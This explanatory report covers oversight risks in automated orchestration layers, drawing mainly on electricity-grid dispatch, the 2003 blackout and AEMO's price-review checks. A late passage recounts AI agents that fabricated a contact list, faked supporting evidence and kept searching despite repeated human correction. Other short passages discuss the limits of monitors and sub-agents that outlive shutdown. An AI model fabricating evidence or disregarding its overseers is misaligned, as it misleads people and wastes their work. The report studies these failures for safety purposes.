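# Oversight risks in automated orchestration layers

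## What an orchestration layer does

An orchestration layer is software that assigns tasks, quantities, routes, slots or prices to many participants at once. The participants may be power stations, delivery vans, advertisers, cars or other programs. Much of this software is conventional, meaning that engineers wrote its rules and formulas, but some is machine-learned, meaning that a program derived the rules from data. In the newest cases, a language model called an orchestrator model divides a job among other AI agents.

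Electricity grids have relied on such software for decades, and their operators publish how it works. PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C. Every five minutes, a conventional program calculates how much each power station should produce. PJM's *Manual 11* (2025) describes the cycle, and *Education* (Shah, 2024), a set of PJM training slides, gives typical timings.

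Suppose a run starts at 11:50 to match supply to demand at noon. Meters across the network report flows and output, but some readings are missing and others are wrong. A separate program, the state estimator, checks overlapping readings against one another and against the physics of the network, and produces one consistent picture about once a minute. The dispatch program combines this picture with forecasts of demand and wind, the prices at which owners offer power, and the limits of the lines. It then calculates the cheapest output levels that meet demand within those limits. The calculation takes about a minute and a half, and review takes about two minutes more. Once PJM approves a result, the stations receive their new targets and have from 11:55 until noon to reach them.

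The program also has to estimate each station's output at 11:55, because the run begins before the stations have finished carrying out the previous instruction. In Shah's example, the state estimator puts a station's output at 60 megawatts. The station can change its output by 2 megawatts a minute, and its last instruction was to reach 70. In five minutes it could get anywhere between 50 and 70, so the program assumes it will reach 70 and plans from there. The station can climb another 10 megawatts over the next five minutes, and its new target is 80. If the last instruction had been 90, the program would still have planned from 70, the most the station could reach in the first five minutes.

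A cycle like this is useful only if someone or something checks what the stations do. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs a similar five-minute market in eastern and southern Australia, automates much of this checking. Under AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024), a station that drifts off its target first gets a message asking it to move to the target or submit a new offer. If it does neither, it gets further warnings, and AEMO eventually declares it non-conforming and adds a constraint to the calculation. The constraint usually equals the station's measured output, so the next run is based on what the station is actually producing.

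AEMO also adds up the gaps between target and actual output in each region and averages the total over half an hour, giving the newest reading six times the weight of the oldest. It then uses the result to adjust the next demand forecast. If a region's stations have been falling 30 megawatts short, AEMO plans for 30 megawatts more demand in the next run. A cap of 50 megawatts in the larger regions and 25 in the smaller ones prevents an extreme value from disrupting the system.

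Other orchestration layers follow the same five steps: measure, estimate the state of the whole system, decide, instruct and observe the response. A parcel company's routing software collects van positions and delivery scans, estimates how far behind each round is running, reassigns stops, sends the new lists to the drivers' handsets and monitors the next scans. The steps can take days for a crew roster or thousandths of a second for an advertising auction. In all of these systems, participants see little beyond their own instructions. A power station is told how many megawatts to generate, but only the operator sees the estimate of the network used to set that number.

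### Command, price and advice

Grid operators coordinate power plants by command. One operator, PJM, expects every generator to follow its signal. The owner makes some decisions beforehand, such as the price of its power, the plant's minimum and maximum output, and how fast that output can change. Once the signal arrives, the owner can only comply or report that the plant cannot. Crew scheduling at railways and airlines is similar. Staff may state preferences before the roster comes out. Afterwards, they work their assigned shifts, swap them where the rules allow, or call in sick.

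Online advertising coordinates by price. Software auctions a space on a web page while the page loads, and nobody orders any advertiser to buy. Each advertiser decides how much to spend, whom to reach and what a click or a sale is worth, and it can leave whenever it likes. Bidding software, often supplied by the company that runs the auction, usually sets the individual bids on the advertiser's behalf.

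A navigation app proposes a route, which the driver can follow or ignore. Such advice leaves participants the most freedom, but it also makes planning the most uncertain, because the number of drivers who will follow the app's routes is unknown.

These arrangements overlap (PJM's commands are calculated from price offers), but the distinction affects how easily people can spot a fault. When a power station disregards a command, the operator can see it within minutes. An auction issues no commands, so an advertiser that the software disadvantages just gets fewer customers for its money, as it would in a slow week. A driver who is free to ignore the app cannot see that several thousand others have received the same shortcut.

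### Where people stand

Oversight is the ability of people, or of checks they have set up, to see what a system is doing and correct it in time. This definition includes automatic checks because some orchestration layers act too fast for a person to step in. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight more narrowly, as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening in it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, a test that also suits orchestration layers.

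An override is a human decision that replaces or changes an instruction from the orchestration layer. Shah gives an example of when one is needed. A solar farm is producing 50 megawatts, but its owner has submitted a maximum of 100 to PJM. A power line is overloaded, and more output from the farm would relieve it. The dispatch program instructs the farm to produce 100 megawatts, and its calculations include the extra 50 and show the overload as resolved. But the farm's output doesn't rise, so PJM's energy management system, which uses live measurements, still shows the overload, and the dispatcher has to call on another power station by hand.

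Gaube and colleagues list the general conditions for this to work: the right information must reach the overseer, who must notice it, interpret it correctly, have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and have an available action that suits the situation. The PJM dispatcher had a second source of information about the line and another station to turn to. If either had been missing, the authority to override would have been of little use.

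A fallback lets participants keep working when the orchestration layer is unavailable or people no longer trust it. At PJM the simplest fallback is the last approved instruction, which stays in force until the operator approves another. If the software cannot produce dispatch rates for seven or more of the twelve intervals in a clock hour, PJM treats the market as suspended and sets prices under separate rules. AEMO's procedure lets the operator issue instructions "in some other form" when the normal channels are down.

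People can hold four positions relative to the five-step cycle. The most demanding is approving each decision. Training slides from PJM (2020) show the dispatcher doing this every five minutes by pressing one of three buttons, for a base solution or one manually adjusted up or down. PJM changed the timing of the process in November 2021, but its 2025 manual still requires approval before each dispatch, and the program still offers several solutions based on different assumptions about demand.

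Another possibility is to let the software act while people watch it and step in when something looks wrong. Australia's dispatch is closer to this. According to WattClarity's *The Dispatch Interval in the Real World* (2025), an industry analyst's account, the whole process from gathering data to delivering targets takes about 35 seconds, and participants have their targets about 20 seconds into the five-minute interval. This leaves a person hardly any time to study each result before it goes out, but control-room staff can add constraints that later runs must respect. The core of the process is a conventional optimisation program, though machine learning contributes to the demand forecast.

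People can also set the software's limits before it runs. Sometimes no solution satisfies every constraint on the Australian grid, and a program without further guidance would then return nothing. According to AEMO's *Dispatch information*, staff therefore assign each constraint a penalty price in advance, and the program picks the solution with the smallest total penalty. For the constraint that fixes a non-conforming station's output, the penalty price is 1,160 times the market's price cap. The program thus selects which limit to break in seconds, using a ranking that people had time to debate. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which covers AI in critical infrastructure, reserves this kind of full automation for routine operation and for physical stabilisation that must be instantaneous. Even in those cases, it calls for people to be able to monitor the system, interrupt it and take control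 in time.

In the last position, a person is on call, and the system runs alone until it requests help, as when a driverless taxi sends a question to remote staff. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed AI assistant for grid operators that would raise an alarm in advance whenever its confidence in its own next action was low. One person can serve many machines this way, but a system that is wrong and highly confident does not request help.

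Real control rooms mix these positions, and the same person may hold more than one. Some correction also happens outside real time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the real-time overseer, who changes a single output, from developers, who study results over weeks and redesign the system, and from compliance staff, who enforce legal and contractual duties. They warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many AI models interact.

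### What automation does to the people who watch it

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considered process plants and aircraft flight decks, gives the standard account of why watching an automated system is difficult. A designer who thinks the human operator unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also loses the easy work that kept them in practice, so their skill fades. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Somebody who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry lacks that understanding. Watching the system all day does not provide it either, since even highly motivated people cannot keep effective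 visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

The paper draws on other people's studies and on industrial experience, and contains no measurements of its own. Of the four positions, its argument is most worrying for the person on call, who gets the least practice and the least warning. Someone who approves a dispatch every five minutes at least stays familiar with the grid. Bainbridge had a different objection to that role. If a computer took over the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, then the person cannot check in real time that it has followed its rules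 correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

That judgement is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The bias is distinct from loss of skill, because it can affect people who would have reached the right answer unaided. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and names automation bias as something overseers must stay alert to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on language-model agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect the bias with "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. They think Bainbridge's argument also applies to these agents, but describe the evidence for this as still emerging.

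Some designers try to weaken the bias by changing what the software displays. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, an AI-based tool in an electricity transmission operator's control room. It presents a range of possible actions with the evidence for and against each, so the human operator has to choose among them rather than just accept or reject a single recommendation. This seems sensible, but it takes time, and an operator with two minutes for each review can weigh only a limited number of options.

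Automation bias matters more in an orchestration layer than in a tool that advises one person on one case, because a single careless approval can send wrong instructions to hundreds of participants within a minute. Such a layer can also fail in other ways. Two further questions are how failures at this level differ from the failure of one power station, van or AI agent, and which ways of monitoring, overriding and stopping these systems have worked when people needed them.

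## How coordination failures differ from the failure of one agent

A coordination failure differs from the failure of a single participant in several ways, though some of these differences are better supported than others. Power grid operators, for example, hold reserves to cover the lost output when one station trips. But if the dispatch program sends out bad targets, every station that obeys adds to the error, and each owner can show that the station did as instructed.

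### Many participants fail together

In a common-cause failure, many participants fail together because they share a component, input or instruction. An orchestration layer is a shared component by design. To see why this matters, suppose each car in a fleet of 500 driverless cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping with a fault on any given day.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 500 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one car stops every two days. No cars stop on roughly six days in ten, and five or more stop on the same day only about once in sixteen years. One tow truck would probably be enough. Suppose instead that the only possible fault is in central software that every car needs. Then all 500 cars stop together on an average of one day in 1,000, and none stop on the other days. A stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan has made this pattern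 less hypothetical. The average is still half a car a day and each car is as reliable as before, so a regulator who asked only for average reliability could not tell the two fleets apart.

The difference is in the variance, which measures how widely the daily number of stopped cars spreads around its average. Let N be the number of participants, p the chance that each one fails, and r the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Each participant contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds r times that amount. The total is:

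Variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

For the 500 cars, the variance is about 0.5 when r is 0 and about 250 when r is 1. Even at r = 0.01, a correlation nobody would notice by watching two cars, the variance is six times its value at r = 0. The effect also grows with fleet size, since doubling a large correlated fleet nearly quadruples the variance, while doubling an independent fleet only doubles it.

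The formula gives the size of the spread but doesn't show whether it comes from frequent small failures or rare large ones. Suppose the cars work from ten depots, and each depot has a fault that stops all fifty of its cars one day in a thousand. The average correlation across the fleet is then about 0.1, and the variance is about 25. A fleet without depots, in which a tenth of each car's risk comes from the central software, has nearly the same variance. But the first fleet loses fifty cars about every hundred days, which gives its staff regular practice. The second loses all 500 about once in 27 years, so its staff may never have seen the failure they are there to handle.

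Shared causes also undermine backups, which is why engineers began studying such causes. In their teaching slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study. Suppose two automatic checks each miss one bad instruction in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both checks miss about one bad instruction in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a common data feed, both miss the same instruction about eleven times as often. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports from experience that the potential for common-cause failure often adds substantially to the risk from a lapse at a plant.

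A backup can also lead people to take more risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because each joint had a second O-ring seal, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Language models that check one another may also fail together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

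### Each part can work as designed

The car ferry system serving the islands off Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars would not drive off on arrival. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and the motion of the ferries had triggered the devices. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this incident as an example in which no component failed. The cars also had no coordinator, but were disabled together because they shared a design.

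The Mars Polar Lander, which ran conventional software, was lost even though its legs, sensors, engines and program all met their specifications. Engineers knew that the legs would produce false sensor signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements did not include this. The program registered the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson and her co-authors separate reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, which depends on how its components interact. Reid and colleagues give an invented example with language-model agents. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference, and the chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at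 head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a compulsory field for the departure airport would have prevented the error without any improvement to either agent.

### The fault may be in nobody's log

When one car breaks down, an engineer can start with that car's log, but after a coordination failure, every participant's log may be in order. For example, a power station's log may show that its output matched its target.

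Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding the cause of a failure when several agents are involved. The record may be incomplete or scattered. The decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two obstacles. In the third case, investigators can attribute the outcome only to the agents as a group.

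*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a logical limit on monitoring. Suppose two runs of an AI system could leave identical internal records, although the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must then give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. The paper's example is a citation, which looks the same on the page whether or not the cited work exists, so somebody has to search the literature to check it.

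The argument shows that a monitor of this kind cannot be certain, though it could still be right nearly all the time. How often such pairs of runs arise is a separate, empirical question. In practice, a second check on a coordinator is most useful when it draws on different evidence. At PJM, for example, only live measurements from a separate system showed that the solar farm had not relieved the overload.

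### Outsiders, stopping and blame

An orchestration layer works toward goals that its owner sets, usually to serve participants faster or at lower cost. It can harm other people whose losses it doesn't measure. A navigation app may save each driver two minutes by filling a residential street with traffic, and residents who don't use the app can't put pressure on its owner by leaving. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow, suggests that the risk to a system's operators may be bearable, the risk to users and innocent bystanders less so, and the risk to future generations least of all. The entry also describes how a firm can lose its incentive to prevent harm. A large reinsurer found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by careful underwriting, so it cut back its property inspectors. More fires and explosions followed, and the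 public suffered the losses.

Stopping the system can also do harm. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because aborting puts the aircraft in a safe state, the surrounding airspace is usually almost empty, and the sailor can decide without knowing what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, however, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots still need the power to abort, but only the airport and air traffic control can remove the risk of collision with departing aircraft, by changing procedures or runways.

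Shutting down most orchestration layers does not safely stop the systems they coordinate. If a grid operator switches off its dispatch program, the stations hold their old targets while demand changes. Language-model agents pose a different problem. If someone terminates a supervising agent, the agents it launched can keep running unseen. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent, along with time limits so that any agent left without a supervisor eventually stops by itself.

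Responsibility is also harder to assign when several agents contribute to a failure. Leveson and colleagues cite the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which different people made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers, timetables and operation, and none of them knew how their choices would combine. Adding overseers can make this division of responsibility worse. Leveson and Thomas note that when two controllers act on the same process, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem. A single chain of command makes duties clearer but slows the response. Blame tends to fall on whoever was operating the system. Perrow writes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investigators blamed operators for cutting back the emergency cooling water, although they had been trained to do so. Li and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple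 zones" for operators who are blamed for accidents they lacked the evidence, time or power to prevent.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Three Mile Island was also the starting point for the general theory Perrow set out in a 1984 book. He identifies two properties that together make a system prone to unforeseen accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, often through shared connections, feedback loops and indirect measurements. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps cannot wait or change order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack to absorb a mistake.

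A system can be tightly coupled or complex without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it gives way, everyone understands what is happening, even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can take a class and a bad decision can wait or be reversed. The dangerous systems are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and staff could have handled any of the four alone. Together, they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he stresses that they are rare.

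Grid dispatch fits the description fairly well. It has a five-minute deadline, it relies on an estimate of the network's state, and each run depends on the response to the last. Perrow himself puts power grids among the tightly coupled systems. A parcel network has more slack, because a van that misses a delivery today can usually make it tomorrow.

Perrow's theory also poses a dilemma for oversight. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because events move fast and only the centre sees the whole, but complex systems need local decisions, because the people closest to a small, odd failure are the ones likely to understand it. Perrow doubts that a system can be both centralised and decentralised at once, and sees no clear solution short of a costly redesign. He also doubts that more safeguards would solve the problem, arguing in *Normal Accidents* that typical precautions add complexity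 and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

### Criticisms of Perrow

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling matter, but think Perrow defines them too loosely to predict much. He illustrates complexity with a long list of features, and he gives each industry a single position on his chart although designs within it vary. The accident record fits the chart poorly. The chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the dangerous corner, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. It puts mining and manufacturing in safer positions, but mines, refineries and chemical plants have a bad accident history. It also classes spacecraft as tightly coupled, although their designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs.

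Perrow admits that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, in which case the accidents cannot confirm his theory. But he cites one later study of chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling separately and supported the theory.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers on high-reliability organisations studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, which all did hazardous work with very few accidents. They credited technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, duplicated checks, and letting front-line staff decide in a crisis. If they are right, good organisation can prevent the accidents that Perrow thinks are inevitable.

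This evidence also has weaknesses. The researchers picked organisations with good records, so they could not show that the practices they saw had caused those records. Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the cases were tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and left enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. The organisations also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, which few companies running new software could claim.

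The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against near misses in the US nuclear arsenal, and Perrow reports that the high-reliability theory did worse. Leveson and colleagues think the same near misses could equally be evidence that the defences were robust. Case histories may not be able to settle the argument.

Perrow has also narrowed his claim. He does not count Challenger, Chernobyl or the Bhopal chemical disaster as true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. Many small computer failures occurred at the year 2000 rollover but stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. For orchestration layers, the useful part of his theory is probably the two questions it raises about a particular design, which are what the participants share and how long anyone has before an error spreads.

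### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, issues instructions, receives feedback and keeps a system within limits. An accident means the control was inadequate, whether or not any part broke. Air traffic control, one of her examples, keeps aircraft apart and makes good use of the airspace, neither of which a single flight can do alone.

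Leveson and Thomas teach a method in which analysts check each instruction for four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table's example is an invented dispatch program that can instruct a power station to raise its output from 200 to 250 megawatts by noon.

| How the instruction can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The program does not give it | Demand is about to exceed supply, and no other station can fill the gap |
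| The program gives it | The only line out of the station is already full |
| The program gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The extra power arrives before another station has made room on the line |
| The program ends it too soon or keeps it in force too long | Demand drops at 12:05, and the station goes on producing 250 megawatts |

The same instruction can be essential in one row and dangerous in another, so analysts must state the circumstances. The final row also shows a weakness of leaving the last approved target in force as a fallback, which keeps the system steady for a while but gradually becomes hazardous.

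Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but an analyst using them can still overlook the circumstances that matter. The solar farm fits none of the types neatly, because the program gave a sensible instruction that the farm could not carry out. A later step of the method covers such cases by examining how correct instructions fail to be carried out. Orchestration layers complicate the analysis further because they send many instructions at once. Advice to take a side street is harmless when one driver gets it but harmful when several thousand do, so the analyst has to count all the other instructions among the circumstances of each one.

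The handbook also reports that the method found every accident scenario that older techniques did, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson and Thomas are describing their own method, so this claim calls for some caution. Still, the table covers the right questions and takes an afternoon to draw up.

### Are these just bugs?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that coordination failures need no special remedy, only better programming and testing. The ferry cars had a badly designed anti-theft device, the Mars lander had a missing requirement, and the October 2025 outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services began with a defect in conventional software. Reid and colleagues say that many, though not all, of the failures they describe spread or amplify an error by a single agent.

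The objection is largely right about causes, but it is less useful for finding and correcting the fault. Engineers can compare one faulty car with the others in its fleet, and withdraw it while the rest keep running. If all 500 cars run the same faulty program, engineers have no healthy car for comparison and no spare fleet to send out. Ordinary testing may also miss the fault if it appears only when many participants interact over time.

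A second objection is that coordination prevents many failures. If airlines chose their landing times independently, too many aircraft would try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Australia's automatic dispatch checks likewise correct for regional shortfalls that no single station could detect. A fair comparison is between a coordinated system and the same participants acting independently, who may also fail together, as the ferry cars did.

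Central software can reduce the average number of stopped cars in a fleet while making it more likely that they all stop at once. Suppose it halves each car's risk of a fault in a fleet of 500, but also stops the whole fleet one day in 10,000. The average falls from 0.5 stopped cars a day to 0.3, but the variance rises about fiftyfold. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose 500 cars at once than one by one. It could be far worse for a city whose ambulances have to get past the stopped cars.

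The distinction therefore concerns which correction would work, not whether coordination failures have special causes. A rough test is to ask whether replacing one participant would have prevented the harm, or whether somebody had to change what the participants shared. The answer can change while a failure is under way. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents from several companies share files and a chat. At first, only o3 had made an error. Then Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. After that, replacing o3 would not have been enough. As Reid and colleagues recount, four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each lost more than eight hours of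 working time before a person ended the search.

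## Wrong inputs and the automatic checks for them

A dispatch program can apply every rule correctly and still send bad targets to a whole region if its readings are wrong. Meters drift, communication links drop out, and staff forget to tell the software that a line is down. On 9 December 2024, electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria appeared to fall by 3,100 megawatts in five minutes. AEMO later reported suspect readings from a single generating unit that afternoon, according to WattClarity's *Suspect SCADA drove data discrepancy on 9th December 2024*. Grid operators have had half a century to build defences against such errors, and nearly all of these defences are in conventional software.

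### How a state estimator finds a bad reading

Fred Schweppe and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out the standard method around 1970. The state estimator searches for the set of voltages, with a size and a phase angle at every substation, that best explains all the readings together. Given those voltages, the physics of the network determines what every meter ought to show. The program adjusts the voltages until this sum is as small as possible:

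J = sum over all meters of ((reading − calculated value) / σ)²

Here σ is a meter's typical error, so the method gives more weight to accurate meters. It can find errors only if there are more readings than unknowns.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out, with no losses, and each meter has a typical error of 2 megawatts. The incoming meter reads 108, and the outgoing ones read 60 and 40. The best fit is 105.3 in, and 62.7 and 42.7 out. Every reading is 2.7 megawatts from its fitted value, so the program can detect that something is probably wrong but cannot identify which meter is at fault.

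A second meter on the incoming line, reading 100 megawatts, lets the program identify the bad reading. The best fit becomes 103.2 megawatts in, and 61.6 and 41.6 out. The residuals, which are the gaps between readings and fitted values, are 4.8 megawatts for the first incoming meter, 3.2 for the second and 1.6 for each outgoing one. The program divides each residual by its normal spread, which gives scores of 3.1, 2.1, 1.3 and 1.3. Under a common rule, a score above 3 indicates bad data, so the program drops the first meter and fits again. The other three readings then agree exactly.

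But suppose both incoming meters read 108 because a technician calibrated them with the same faulty instrument. The fit moves towards them, and each wrong meter scores 1.0 while each correct one scores 2.5. No score passes 3, and the correct meters look worse than the faulty ones. The test assumes independent errors, so it can miss errors that share a cause.

Frozen readings are also hard to find. A meter that keeps repeating its last value fits the other readings until conditions change, and if a whole substation freezes at once, its readings still agree with one another. Finding them requires a different kind of check, such as one on the age of the data. The estimator also needs a correct record of which lines are in service. If a line has tripped but is still listed as connected, the equations are wrong even when every meter is right, and the program may fail to reach a solution.

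### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Both kinds of problem occurred in the American Midwest on the day of the largest blackout in North American history. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the day in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw grid reliability in a region that included the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. At 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution with a large mismatch because a line in Indiana had tripped but the software still listed it as in service.

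An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the line's status and got a good solution at about 13:00. He then forgot to switch the trigger back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the program failed again because the software had not registered that another line, in Ohio, had tripped at 14:02. It did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04.

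Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working at 14:14 and gave no sign that it had. The server that hosted it failed at 14:41, and the backup failed at 14:54. Support staff knew about the server failures and had restarted the main server by 15:08, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines in the Cleveland-Akron area touched trees and tripped. Other organisations phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because their own out-of-date information looked normal.

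By about 15:46 the people involved had begun to understand the danger. The Task Force concluded that the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and that even this may have been too late. Another major line tripped just before 16:06, two minutes after MISO's estimator recovered. The cascade was essentially over by 16:13. It affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario.

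Untrimmed trees tripped the three lines, so the software failures did not start the blackout. But the failures left operators without a correct picture of the grid for about an hour and a half, when they might otherwise have acted. In a control room that relies on alarms, silence can mean either that all is well or that the alarm software has failed. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal that triggers a separate alarm if it stops.

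AEMO had heartbeat signals in January 2021, but nobody had connected them to an alarm. According to AEMO's *Final Report* (2021), at 13:44 on 24 January an operator silenced a repeating alarm twice within about 25 seconds, which was normal practice. A software bug corrupted the copy of this action on a standby server. The system that kept the backups identical then spread the fault to both control centres. Monitoring software recorded delayed heartbeats at 13:47 and 13:49. At 15:17 a generating company, Snowy Hydro, rang to say that its control signals had been arriving late since about 13:56.

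AEMO lost its readings from the whole eastern and southern grid at 15:46 and began to recover them at 16:41. The supplier had recommended a patch for the bug three days earlier, and AEMO had planned to install it in March.

The fallback kept the grid secure. Network owners still had their own readings and watched the grid for AEMO, while generators followed their market targets by hand. Such losses of readings are fairly common. WattClarity mentions an AEMO report on 18 incidents involving failed readings in just under three years. AEMO's *Final Report* (2024) on the April 2023 market suspension describes how it followed from a total loss of readings from Victoria's transmission network. WattClarity reports another suspension, in New South Wales, on 23 March 2026.

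### Australia's check on its own prices

The Australian dispatch program calculates prices along with output targets, so a false reading can move a lot of money in five minutes. In *Proposed Code Change to Introduce Revision of Dispatch Pricing* (2005), AEMO's predecessor, NEMMCO, asked for a way to correct prices calculated from wrong inputs. Such inputs had distorted prices four times in 2004, sending them as high as $9,600 per megawatt-hour and as low as −$1,000. The proposal combined an automatic trigger with human judgement, because software could not reliably tell a wrong result from an unusual but correct one. NEMMCO thought control-room staff could normally tell the difference "reliably and quickly".

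AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2019) sets out the triggers in force in 2021. Every five minutes, the software compares each region's price and the planned flows on its links to other regions with those of the previous interval. It flags the interval if both the price and a flow have jumped in the same region.

If both prices are above $20, the price test requires a change of more than three times the smaller price, or four times in Tasmania. If either price is $20 or less, the change must exceed $60, or $80 in Tasmania. Signs are ignored when comparing prices with $20. The flow test uses a fixed threshold of between 80 and 500 megawatts for each link and direction. Only the price test applies to a region cut off from its neighbours.

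At 14:55 on 5 January 2021, for example, the South Australian price went from −$190 to $15.17. The smaller figure is below $20, so the $60 limit applied, and the change of about $205 exceeded it. Planned flow on the Heywood link to Victoria changed by 189 megawatts, above the threshold of 150. The software flagged the interval, but the inputs were correct, and the price had changed because generators raised their offers.

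Flagging a price triggers a notice to the market that the price is not yet firm. Staff then have 30 minutes to decide whether to accept it, and may reject it only if an input appears manifestly incorrect. If they reject it, the software substitutes prices from the most recent interval that was not under review. If nobody decides in time, the software accepts the original price. NEMMCO chose 30 minutes because an error that took longer to find would probably need detailed analysis lasting at least until the end of the next working day.

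Rejecting a price changes what people pay, but by then the power stations have already acted on their targets. The 2005 proposal therefore included compensation for generators that had raised their output at a price AEMO's predecessor later withdrew. Correcting a price also requires a usable replacement. In Western Australia's separate market, staff recognised bad readings in June 2025 but had no suitable replacement prices. AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report June 2025* (2025) says the affected intervals were "replaced with themselves", meaning the original prices stood.

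### What the reviewers caught in 2021

AEMO must assess this process every year. Its *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) reports 616 flagged intervals in 2021. Five of these contained wrong inputs, which came from three incidents.

| Date | What went wrong | Flagged intervals with wrong inputs | Reviewers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
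| 24 January | AEMO lost its readings from the grid | 2 | Accepted |
| 27 January | Someone accidentally disabled a protection scheme on the cable between Tasmania and Victoria | 1 | Accepted |
| 17 June | Metering work at a Victorian substation produced false readings | 2 | Rejected |

The reviewers had good clues on 17 June that the input data might be wrong. According to AEMO's *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021), AEMO had given permission for the work at the substation that morning, and alarms for suspect data there began at about 12:10. Staff replaced some readings manually, but the dispatch calculation continued to use others.

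The false readings made a transformer appear close to overload. The program could not satisfy the limit that protected the transformer, and the resulting penalty drove Victoria's raw price, before the market cap applied, from $204 to $15,000 and then to almost $1.4 million. Staff replaced the last bad values at 12:29 and withdrew the first faulty price at 12:34, about six minutes before the deadline. They replaced the prices for four intervals in all, but the triggers had picked out only two, which is probably why the annual review counts two.

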